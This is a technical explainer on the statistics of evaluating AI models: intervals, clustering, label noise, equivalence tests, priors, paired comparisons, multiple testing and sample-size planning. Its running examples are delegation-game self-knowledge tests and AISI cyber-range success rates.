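*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), developed at the UK AI Security Institute, provides a general framework for hierarchical models of question-and-answer benchmarks and tests of AI agents. A hierarchical model can include several kinds of cluster at once, for example when ten games with different histories all use the same 50 questions. Resampling only questions or only games would miss the other kind of cluster.

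*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. The bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially between data conditions, while the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to this change. NIST is more reserved about mixed models, a closely related family. In its comparison, well-specified mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods and used the data more efficiently. However, they relied on more assumptions, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

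With few clusters, such as three teammate histories, there is too little data to estimate precisely how much the clusters differ, so the prior distribution for that spread largely determines the interval's width. Using a prior is still better than assuming no spread, provided the evaluator reports it and shows how the interval changes under another one.

### An interval four times as wide

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows how much clustering can matter with current models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B played four games in which the best move depends on how many steps ahead the opponent reasons. In each trial, the model either read a description of the opponent or could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, much as a model in the Delegate Game sees its teammate's record. Each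 model played each of the 160 combinations of game, opponent and information 20 times, for 3,200 trials per model.

The 20 repetitions of each combination shared a prompt, a game and any history, and the temperature was only 0.2. Zhang and Sarkar therefore supplemented their Wilson intervals with a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole combinations. Across the four models, the bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. With 20 trials per cluster, the largest possible ratio is about √20, or 4.5, so the repetitions were nearly redundant. Squaring 4.1 gives a design effect of about 17, which means the 3,200 trials provide about as much information as 190 independent ones.

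The ratio was 7.6 for all four models together. Zhang and Sarkar attribute this to the pooled sample covering the most combinations. Cluster size is a better explanation, because the ratio can exceed 4.5 only if each pooled cluster contains the trials of several models. With four models, each cluster has 80 trials.

How wide the interval should be depends on what the claim is about. If it is only about these 160 combinations, with the same prompts and histories, the interval can be less than half as wide as Wilson's. A claim about how the models would do in new games needs a much wider interval than the bootstrap's, because combinations from the same game also resemble each other. When the past moves were most informative, Qwen chose the correct action in 90.5%, 64.4%, 10% and 1% of trials in the four games. Treating the games as four observations gives an average of 41% plus or minus 68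 points, so the study can't support a claim about games in general.

### Noise in the baseline label

Each question's row in the two-by-two table depends on whether the model was right at baseline, but a single baseline run may not be reliable. In Ackerman's game, models changed nearly 30% of their baseline answers on the questions they chose to answer themselves. Delegated questions have no second answer to compare, so the evaluator has to rely on the baseline result.

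Suppose a share f₁ of the trials labelled right are ones the model would now get wrong, and a share f₀ of those labelled wrong are ones it would now get right. If these labelling errors are unrelated to the model's confidence, then:

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − f₁ − f₀) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A changed answer doesn't always change the label, since a model can switch from one wrong option to another. If 15% of the labels in each row are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.70 appears as 0.64, and if 30% are wrong, it appears as 0.58. When accuracy is unchanged, the gain from choosing which questions to delegate shrinks by the same factor as the AUROC's margin above 0.5.

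Label errors lower AUROC more when baseline accuracy is far from 50%. Suppose 5% of the questions a model would get right are mislabelled as wrong, and 5% of those it would get wrong are mislabelled as right. At 50% accuracy, a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.77. At 90% accuracy it falls to 0.70, because few questions are labelled wrong and nearly a third of those are mislabelled.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect. Labels are most likely to be wrong on questions the model answers inconsistently, and its confidence on those is usually middling, so these errors distort the ranking less than random errors would. The bias is still towards 0.5, and a confidence interval does not account for it. A bootstrap over trials keeps the recorded labels, so with thousands of trials the interval would narrow around 0.64 and exclude the true 0.70.

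Repeating the baseline can help. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, a single run mislabels it 20% of the time, and the majority result of five runs mislabels it 6% of the time. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, neither label is correct, so it is better to record the share of runs it got right than to force a choice.

But repeated baseline runs have to vary whatever makes the answers change. Ackerman used the most common answer over repeated samples for three of the smaller models, and the most probable answer for models that expose token probabilities. Both methods reduce random variation under the baseline prompt, but the game uses a different prompt, and Ackerman notes that changing the context alone can alter a model's answers. Ten baseline runs at temperature 0 would agree almost perfectly and still mislabel the same questions, while five differently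 worded prompts would reveal some of this instability.

Ackerman also replaced the right-or-wrong label with the spread of the model's token probabilities over the answer options at baseline. The highest partial correlation with delegation decisions for any model was then nearly 0.5, compared with 0.3 using the label. Label noise probably explains only part of this difference, because even an error-free label is a coarse measure of how sure a model was.

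## What can be concluded from a wide interval, for one model or between two?

In the shared example, the model's decisions have an AUROC of 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.67. The interval includes 0.5, so the test detected no self-knowledge. It also includes 0.64, the value for the earlier model with a well-placed threshold and an internal signal whose AUROC was 0.70. The data therefore don't show that the model lacks self-knowledge.

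A 50-trial evaluation often misses a real effect. If the true AUROC of the decisions were 0.64, the interval would exclude 0.5 in only about 54% of such evaluations.

### Showing that an effect is small

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) distinguishes "no evidence of a difference" from "evidence of no meaningful difference". To claim the second, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which starts from a margin, the range of effects too small to matter. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is below the upper end of the margin and the other for whether it is above the lower end. If both are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim equivalence.

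This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough to keep the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence to at most 5%, because the true effect can't be both above the upper end and below the lower end.

Suppose the evaluator decided in advance that an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 would count as no useful self-knowledge. The 90% interval is 0.54 ± 1.645 × 0.068, or 0.43 to 0.65, which extends past both ends of that margin. The result is inconclusive, since it shows neither an effect nor the absence of a meaningful one. Fifty trials were too few for the interval to fit inside the margin, because even an observed AUROC of 0.50 would have an interval from 0.39 to 0.61. The evaluator can still report that the data exclude an AUROC above 0.65 at the one-sided 5% level.

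Tomek and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing a margin. Drug regulators accept two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measured levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. In a delegation test, the evaluator can choose the margin by its effect on the score. The gain from choosing which questions to delegate is 2p(1 − p) × (AUROC − 0.5), so an AUROC margin of 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 correct answers per 100 questions at 50% baseline accuracy, but only 0.9 at 90%.

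An evaluator who has already seen the result can always find a margin that fits it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard primer, therefore recommends specifying the margin beforehand. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models are "near-lossless", committed in its registration not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence. *PRISM* (2026) added a margin of ±7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion after its results were known, so it labels the analysis exploratory. Because it made five equivalence claims, it also used 98% intervals instead of 90% ones.

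A small exam may have too few questions to establish equivalence within a narrow margin. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) set a margin of ±2 percentage points for changes in accuracy on a law school admission exam. It applied the equivalence test to 1,037 questions but not to an official exam with 77, where a net change of two correct answers moves accuracy by 2.6 points.

With enough data, a difference can be both statistically significant and too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with an equivalence margin of ±10 points. Four models had a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models met the equivalence criterion.

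In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC of their reports was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the excess over 0.5 below 0.15 percentage points. The corresponding bound in the 50-trial example is 15 points.

The number of trials explains only part of this precision. If there were no ties and the two runs in each pair were unrelated, the 90% interval would extend about 0.6 points to each side. The much tighter bound implies that the models' reports hardly differed between altered and unaltered runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647,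 so equivalence on one measure is not evidence of equivalence on another.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis can narrow a wide interval by combining the data with a prior distribution. The table shows results for the shared example under three priors, using normal approximations. The second and third priors are centred on 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05.

| Prior for AUROC | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability above 0.5 | Probability above 0.6 |
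|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.67 | 72% | 19% |
| Standard deviation 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.64 | 69% | 10% |
| Standard deviation 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.59 | 64% | 2% |

Under all three priors, the model is somewhat more likely than not to have some self-knowledge. But the probability of an AUROC above 0.6 falls from 19% to 2% across the three, so any conclusion about that depends mostly on the prior. An evaluator should state the prior and the reason for it, repeat the analysis with at least one other prior, and report which conclusions change.

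Earlier results can help justify a prior. The highest partial correlation among Ackerman's 68 results was 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if right and wrong trials are evenly split and so are answers and delegations. An AUROC of 0.65 is three standard deviations above 0.5 under the narrowest prior and 1.5 under the middle one. The largest of 68 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a prior with a width between these two would fit better.

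*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses uniform priors so that the benchmark results determine the intervals. It warns that an informative prior gives the best intervals only if it matches the truth, which evaluators rarely know. Uniform priors are still assumptions. If the evaluator gives them to the two rates behind the AUROC (the share of right trials answered and the share of wrong trials delegated), they imply a one-in-four chance that the AUROC is below 0.25 or above 0.75. With 50 trials this assumption hardly matters, and the interval is 0.41 to 0.66.

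### Overlapping intervals

Suppose a second model, tested on 50 different questions, has an AUROC of 0.64 with an interval from 0.51 to 0.77. We can't conclude that it has more self-knowledge than the first model just because its interval excludes 0.5 and the first model's doesn't. That conclusion requires an interval for the difference between the two AUROCs. For two independent results, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here √(0.068² + 0.068²) = 0.096. The difference is 0.10, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.29, which includes zero, so the data don't show that the models differ.

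Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal either. If two estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77. When the two intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006 (also noted in Arawjo, 2026, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*). Bars showing one standard error on each side mislead in the opposite direction. When they just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, so a visible gap between them can easily be due to chance.

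### Two results on the same questions

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. This shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. Suppose a second model gets 33 of the 50 questions in the shared example right, eight more than the first.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model right | 23 | 2 | 25 |
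| First model wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

The difference in accuracy is 16 percentage points. If the two results are treated as independent, the interval has a half-width of 19 points and includes zero. The paired analysis uses the difference on each question, which is −1, 0 or 1. The variance of these differences is the share of questions on which the models disagree minus the square of the average difference, or 12/50 − 0.16² = 0.214. The standard error is √(0.214/50) = 0.065, which gives an interval from 3 to 29 points.

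McNemar's test uses only the 12 disagreements. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that two or fewer of the 12 would favour the first model is 1.9%, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.039. The same test works for delegation rates, for example when one model plays with two different teammates.

The scores of these two models have a correlation of 0.55, so pairing reduces the variance of the difference by slightly more than half. (Miller's example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.) Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra trials. However, the simple paired interval relies on a normal approximation, which is less reliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found in simulations that only Bayesian intervals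 came close to their intended coverage, and they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing.

McNemar's test isn't suitable for comparing two models' accuracy when answering, because they usually choose to answer different questions. The test would be valid if restricted to questions both models answered, but the result would then apply to a different and probably easier set.

**AUROC.** DeLong's method has a paired version for comparing two confidence signals on the same right and wrong trials. The evaluator calculates each trial's share under both signals, as before, and subtracts the second share from the first. The evaluator then calculates the variance of these differences separately for right and wrong trials, divides each variance by the number of trials in its group, and adds the two results to get the squared standard error of the difference in AUROC.

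Suppose the model in the shared example plays again with a new prompt. Among the 25 right trials, it now answers two that it had delegated and delegates one that it had answered. Among the 25 wrong trials, it delegates five more. Its AUROC rises from 0.54 to ½ × (18/25 + 15/25) = 0.66. The interval for the improvement is −0.07 to 0.31 if the two results are treated as independent, and 0.01 to 0.23 if they are paired by trial.

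That interval excludes zero, but it depends on only eight changed decisions, seven of which were improvements. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is only suggestive.

The paired DeLong method doesn't work when two models have different baseline results. On 12 questions in the table above, one model was right and the other was wrong, so the models have no common set of right and wrong trials. The evaluator can instead draw whole questions with replacement, keep both models' results for each question together, and recompute both AUROCs in every resample.

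The same paired bootstrap works for regret. With a teammate at t = 0.7, the new prompt lowers hindsight regret from 0.258 to 0.182. Treating the two results as independent gives a reduction of 0.076 ± 0.115, while pairing them gives 0.076 ± 0.061. A formula is enough for this interval because hindsight regret is an average over trials. The bootstrap is more useful when the evaluator has to estimate the reference policy from the same data, because each resample can repeat the estimation.

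### Three successes in ten runs, then six

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

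The success rate doubled, but the Wilson intervals run from 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the second. The attempts aren't paired, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. Fisher's exact test fixes the total at nine successes in 20 attempts and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the checkpoints were equally capable. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed, and the first checkpoint has three successes or fewer in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.37.

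An interval for the difference is more informative. Combining the two Wilson intervals, as for AUROC earlier, gives a range from −12 to +60 points, so the newer checkpoint could be slightly worse or much better. With ten attempts each, we can detect only very large differences. Given 3 successes for the first checkpoint, the second would have needed at least 9 for a p-value below 0.05.

With uniform priors on both success rates, the probability that the newer checkpoint is better is 90%. This is compatible with the p-value because the two numbers measure different things, and because Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova explain that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, one assuming perfect performance and the other the worst possible. Here, those priors would reduce the probability from 90% to 81.5%.

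AISI also had evidence from a second range, "Cooling Tower", that the newer checkpoint was stronger. That checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier one also had ten attempts there, an exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which makes a real improvement more plausible than the first range alone does.

One success is enough to show that a model can complete the range, so AISI's statements about the first completions don't depend on a p-value or a comparison of rates. GPT-5.5 later completed the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, the same count as the first checkpoint. This doesn't show that the two are equally capable, because the interval for the difference between their success rates runs from about −36 to +36 percentage points.

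AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, 22 for the first Mythos checkpoint and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Step counts capture more information about each attempt than success or failure does. AISI's charts shade the range from the worst to the best attempt, which is not a confidence interval. More attempts usually narrow a confidence interval, but they can never narrow this range.

### Many models and many question sets

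Ackerman tested 17 models on four question sets, which gives 68 intervals. If no model had any self-knowledge, about 5% of the 95% intervals, or 3.4, would still be expected to exclude zero. Half of those, or 1.7, would be above zero and look like successes. The chance of at least one apparent success would be about 82% if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the models answered the same questions. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of apparent successes.

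The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% risk by the number of tests. With 68 tests, each needs a p-value of 0.0007, and the intervals become about 1.7 times as wide. *NOLLI* uses Holm's version, which applies this strict threshold to the smallest p-value and gradually relaxes it for the others. This gives the same protection and detects more real effects.

With 447 to 500 questions, a partial correlation has a standard error of about 0.045, so a single result is significant above roughly 0.09. The Bonferroni threshold is about 0.16. Ackerman's highest value, 0.3, is well above both. Chance would also very rarely produce a significant positive effect on all four sets, which a few models showed. But with 68 tests, an isolated correlation of 0.1 on one set would be expected even if no model had any self-knowledge.

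The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of models. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, and about seven of those would differ significantly at the 5% level on a question set even if all the models were equally good. An evaluator can reduce this problem by naming the few comparisons of interest before running the test. Reporting only the significant differences afterwards makes the problem worse, because readers can't tell how many other comparisons were made.

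### Why significant results from small tests are too large

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.54 and the standard error is 0.07. The 95% interval lies entirely above 0.5 only if the estimate is at least 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.07 = 0.637. The true excess over 0.5 is 0.04, so any estimate that reaches this threshold overstates the excess by a factor of at least 3.4.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed calculating three quantities for such cases. Power is the probability of a significant result. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign. The table shows how all three change with the standard error for a true AUROC of 0.54, using the normal approximation.

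| Standard error | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 9% | 4.2 | 6% |
| 0.04 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 52% | 1.4 | below 0.1% |
| 0.014 | 82% | 1.1 | below 0.1% |

At a standard error of 0.07, statistically significant estimates are typically around 0.67. If several groups each ran a 50-trial test and published only significant results, those results would consistently appear to show substantial self-knowledge, but most would be exaggerated by a factor of three or more.

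Gelman and Carlin stress that the assumed true effect has to come from outside the study. If the evaluator assumed that the true effect equaled the observed 0.67, the test would seem to have good power and little exaggeration. In one of their examples, a survey of almost 3,000 people found that attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below one point. Even if the true difference were one point, statistically significant estimates from that survey would be eight times too large on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign.

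Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that Type S errors are conceptually incoherent and that there are better tools for teaching the problem of exaggeration. One is the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant (0.637 in the AUROC example). In a reply on the same page, Gelman defends the calculations as a way to understand what happens when people select results by significance. The dispute matters little here, since both approaches show that an estimate from this test must be large to be significant.

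Exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If evaluators publish every estimate, significant or not, the average is close to the truth. Instead of selecting, Gelman prefers to use multilevel models, the hierarchical models described earlier. They pull estimates towards the group average, which reduces both exaggeration and the need for corrections such as Bonferroni's.

### Standard errors, intervals or gradients

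Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. This takes little space, and readers can use it to calculate an interval at any confidence level or to compare two independent results. But in a chart, a bar of one standard error to each side covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and Arawjo warns that viewers treat it as almost certain to contain that value. A standard error also can't describe a lopsided interval.

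Arawjo therefore recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals. He found that AI developers who show error bars mostly use standard errors, often without saying so. Among the reports he came across, only METR's page on the length of tasks models can complete used 95% intervals.

The sharp ends of these intervals encourage viewers to treat values just inside them as possible and values just outside as impossible. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which viewers made more accurate judgments from gradient plots, whose colour fades with distance from the estimate. He proposes a version for AI evaluations that is solid across the 95% interval and fades through the 99% and 99.9% limits.

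The experiments didn't test Arawjo's version, which still has a visible edge at 95%. The outer limits are also hard to estimate in small samples. With 10,000 bootstrap resamples, only five lie beyond each 99.9% limit, and more resamples can't make up for having only a few wrong trials. A labelled 95% interval is the more practical default for a small evaluation, with standard errors in a table where they are useful. A chart meant to compare two models should show the difference between them with its own interval.

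### What to report

Miller's suggested tables give the number of questions and clusters, the standard errors, and the paired differences with their intervals and correlations. A delegation test needs some further details:

- the four counts in the two-by-two table, and the number of answer options
- the teammate's accuracy, and whether the experimenter set it or estimated it
- the confidence level and method for each interval, and what the evaluator treated as a repetition
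- how AUROC counts ties, which bins ECE uses and what a calibrated model would score, and which policy regret refers to
- any equivalence margin or prior, the reason for it, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
- every model, question set and metric tested, including those that showed nothing

For the shared example, the evaluator could report that the decisions had an AUROC of 0.54 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.67, from 25 right and 25 wrong trials). They could add that the test detected no self-knowledge, excluded an AUROC above 0.65 at the one-sided 5% level, and was too small to establish equivalence within ±0.05.

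## How many trials are enough, and which design choices make intervals narrower?

An evaluator can choose the number of trials in advance by working backwards from the interval they want. For a metric that averages over trials, the half-width is 1.96 × √(V/n), where V is the variance of one trial's score. Solving for n gives:

n = V × (1.96 / half-width)²

A right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.25 when the true rate is 50%. A 95% interval with a half-width of 0.10 therefore takes 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 96 trials, and a half-width of 0.05 takes about 384.

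### Sample sizes for each metric

The first three AUROC rows in the table below come from solving the Hanley-McNeil formula for n. The rows for decisions, regret and mean confidence use the variances from the shared 50-trial example. ECE has no simple half-width, so its row gives the number of trials at which a calibrated model's expected ECE falls to the value at the top of the column.

| Metric | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
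|---|---|---|---|
| Rate near 50% | 96 | 384 | 1,067 |
| Accuracy when answering, near 50%, if the model answers 20% of questions | 480 | 1,920 | 5,340 |
| AUROC of 0.70, 50% baseline accuracy | 105 | 415 | 1,150 |
| AUROC of 0.70, 90% baseline accuracy | 225 | 890 | 2,480 |
| AUROC of 0.70, 10% baseline accuracy | 355 | 1,410 | 3,920 |
| AUROC of the decision | 88 | 350 | 980 |
| Hindsight regret, t = 0.5 | 24 | 95 | 265 |
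| Hindsight regret, t = 0.9 | 63 | 250 | 695 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 106 | 425 | 1,180 |
| ECE expected from a calibrated model, ten bins | 100 | 400 | 1,110 |

The formula assumes that confidence varies more in one group than in the other, but the reverse may be true for language models, so a cautious evaluator would plan for 1,410 trials whether accuracy is 90% or 10%. Lowering a calibrated model's expected ECE to 0.02 takes about 2,500 trials with ten bins, or about 780 with three.

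The smallest numbers in the table rely on the normal approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against. With 24 trials, for example, regret would depend on about seven wrong answers and four needless delegations.

The same half-width is also more useful for some metrics than for others. A half-width of 0.05 corresponds to five points per 100 questions for regret, but only 2.5 correct answers per 100 for AUROC at 50% accuracy.

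To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as significant, the evaluator can replace the half-width with that difference and 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. With 50% baseline accuracy, distinguishing a true decision AUROC of 0.64 from 0.5 takes about 92 trials, and distinguishing 0.54 from 0.5 takes about 1,100.

Miller uses this formula to compare two models on the same questions, and finds that detecting a three-point difference in accuracy takes 969 questions. His advice that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 comes from this example. (He uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models' scores, but the covariance he gives implies 1/12, which lowers the number to 727.)

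### The chance of getting a narrow enough interval

These sample sizes don't guarantee the half-width. *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width* (2018) points out that they rely on assumed values, while the eventual interval depends on estimates from the data. An evaluator can therefore also plan for assurance, a chosen probability that the interval will be narrow enough.

*StatClaim* (2026) gives the example of a rate expected to be 30% and a target half-width of at most 0.10 for the 95% interval. With 78 trials, the Wilson interval meets this target if the observed count matches the expected count. Because the count varies randomly, the chance of meeting the target is only about 51%. Five more trials raise it to about 80%. At an expected rate of 50%, no extra trials are needed to allow for this variation, because the interval is widest when the observed rate is 50%. With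 97 trials, the half-width is at most 0.10 whatever the result.

In simulations from *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021), the median interval was about as wide as the target when the sample size was chosen for 50% assurance. At 80% assurance, roughly three-quarters or more of the intervals were narrower than the target.

Assurance requires many more trials when the target is a limit of the interval rather than its width. Shu and Zou consider a test with a true AUROC of 0.9 and equal numbers of positive and negative cases, where the lower limit must be above 0.85. With 202 trials, an estimate of exactly 0.9 would put the lower limit at 0.85. But about half of all estimates fall below 0.9, so the assurance is only 50%.

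Requiring 80% assurance roughly doubles the number of trials, to 412, because it multiplies the number by (2.80/1.96)². The lower limit was above 0.85 in 83% of 10,000 simulated data sets of this size. An older variance formula gives 650 trials for the same case, and 97% of simulations of that size reached the target, so the choice of formula can matter as much as the assurance.

If the true AUROC is 0.7, which is more typical of language models, a 50% chance of getting a lower confidence limit above 0.6 requires 122 trials, and an 80% chance requires 248.

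All these calculations need plausible values for the model's accuracy and the variance of its scores, which earlier results on the same benchmark can supply. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Using results from ten randomly chosen systems, Qiu predicted how the spread of scores on 40 tasks would change if the tasks came from fewer repositories. For designs with at least two repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems. Individual systems varied more, so an evaluator should recheck the precision using the new results.

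### Selecting questions so that half are right

A model with 90% accuracy gets few questions wrong. The evaluator can run the baseline test on a large pool of questions, then select equal numbers that the model answered correctly and incorrectly for the delegation game. For an AUROC half-width of 0.10, this reduces the number of trials needed in the game from between 225 and 355 to 105.

The evaluator still has to find the wrong answers, and finding about 53 of them takes a pool of 525 questions. The whole test then needs 525 baseline answers and 105 decisions, or 630 model calls, compared with 450 to 710 calls without selection. Selection therefore saves money only if decisions cost more than baseline answers, for example because a person plays the teammate. It also helps little at moderate accuracies. At 70% accuracy, a half-width of 0.05 takes 415 trials with a balanced set and 440 to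 550 without selection.

If the evaluator selects at random within the right and wrong groups, the expected AUROC stays the same, but ECE changes. Suppose a model gets 90% of the pool right and always states 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on the pool, but it gets only half of the selected questions right, so its ECE on them is 0.40. Giving each right trial a weight of 1.8 and each wrong one a weight of 0.2 restores the original mix.

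Estimating the delegation rate requires the same weights, which widen its interval. With 100 selected trials and rates near 50% in both groups, the half-width for the whole pool is about 13 points, compared with 10 for a random sample.

Selecting tasks in other ways can change what AUROC measures. Barkan and colleagues, for example, left out tasks that only some models had solved. Using a harder benchmark avoids selecting on results, but the conclusions then apply to harder questions. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses also lower the highest AUROC the model can reach.

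### Choosing the teammate's accuracy

If the experimenter set t, the easiest improvement is to credit each delegated question with t points instead of a random outcome. In the shared example at t = 0.5, this reduces the number of trials needed for a regret half-width of 0.03 from about 650 to 265.

The experimenter can also fix the teammate's record in the examples. If a teammate with t = 0.5 gets exactly 25 of the 50 shown questions right, chance variation in that score no longer affects the model's impression of the teammate's accuracy. Which questions the teammate got right can still matter, so it is useful to test a second history with different right and wrong answers. When Ackerman repeated the game for some models with different histories and questions, the results stayed within the original confidence intervals.

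Setting t close to the model's baseline accuracy makes its decisions more informative, because neither always answering nor always delegating is clearly better. For the earlier model whose internal signal has an AUROC of 0.70, a weak teammate can lower the decision AUROC from 0.64 to 0.60. Distinguishing it from 0.5 then takes about 125 trials instead of 92.

However, delegation decisions have little effect on the score when t is close to p. At p = t = 0.5, a model that delegates at random scores the same as one that always answers, and a decision AUROC of 0.64 adds only seven correct answers per 100 questions. Delegation affects the score more when the teammate is much stronger or weaker, but the score then depends mainly on how often the model delegates overall.

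An evaluator can measure how delegation changes with teammate accuracy by testing several accuracies on the same questions, in separate games. Suppose a model delegates 36% of 100 questions when the teammate is 50% accurate and 56% when the teammate is 90% accurate, and every changed decision is a switch to delegating. The paired interval for the increase is 20 ± 8 percentage points. With 100 different questions for each teammate, it would be 20 ± 14 points.

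These extra games don't add new questions, so they add little evidence for a claim about questions in general. But they give a graded measure of confidence, because the evaluator can rank questions by how many teammates the model kept each one from. With three well-spaced thresholds, the model in the previous example would have an AUROC of about 0.69, close to the 0.70 of its internal signal.

### Repeating questions or adding new ones

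Running each question more times brings diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where the questions' chances of a right answer are evenly spread, two runs reduce the variance of the accuracy estimate by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

If new questions are free to produce, adding them is better than repeating existing ones. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference between two models of 13.2 points or more when each question is asked once, and 7.5 points or more when each is asked ten times. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would lower that minimum to about 4 points.

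A new question can cost more than another answer because experts may have to write and check it. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per question is the square root of the product of two ratios: the variance within questions divided by the variance between them, and the cost of a new question divided by the cost of an answer. In Miller's example with evenly spread chances, the first ratio is 2, so if a new question costs as much as eight answers, the best number of runs is √(2 × 8) = 4.

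*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs. It uses disagreements between runs on the same task to bound the estimation error, so the intervals can be narrower when the runs mostly agree.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In his example, the model always answers correctly at temperature 0 if it was right 60% of the time at temperature 1, and always answers incorrectly if it was right 40% of the time. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single run at temperature 1, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

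For multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, Miller instead recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. In his example, this reduces the variance by the full two-thirds without repeated runs.

In a delegation test, repeated baseline runs also reduce errors in the right-or-wrong labels. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, detecting a true decision AUROC of 0.64 takes about 255 questions with one baseline run and 120 with five.

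The single-run design still needs fewer model calls, about 510 compared with 710. But its AUROC would stay at about 0.58 however many questions the evaluator added. An evaluator can therefore add questions just to detect self-knowledge, but should repeat the baseline to measure how much there is.

### Recording graded confidence

Evaluators need fewer trials if they record graded confidence instead of yes-or-no decisions. If an evaluator could record an internal signal with an AUROC of 0.70, they would need about 54 trials for an 80% chance that the interval lies above 0.5, compared with 92 if they recorded only the decisions. A general preference for high or low ratings also doesn't affect AUROC from graded confidence, as Guggenmos notes.

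However, stated confidence may not reflect the signal behind the decision to delegate. Ackerman found that stated confidence was more strongly related to surface cues of difficulty, such as a question's topic, while delegation decisions were in most cases more strongly related to the model's uncertainty at baseline.

Barkan and colleagues asked for a probability and a decision in the same reply. This takes only one call, but stating a number first could influence the decision. Asking in a separate prompt avoids this but requires another call. For models that expose token probabilities, the evaluator can use the probability that the model answers rather than delegates, which gives a graded measure without asking for one.

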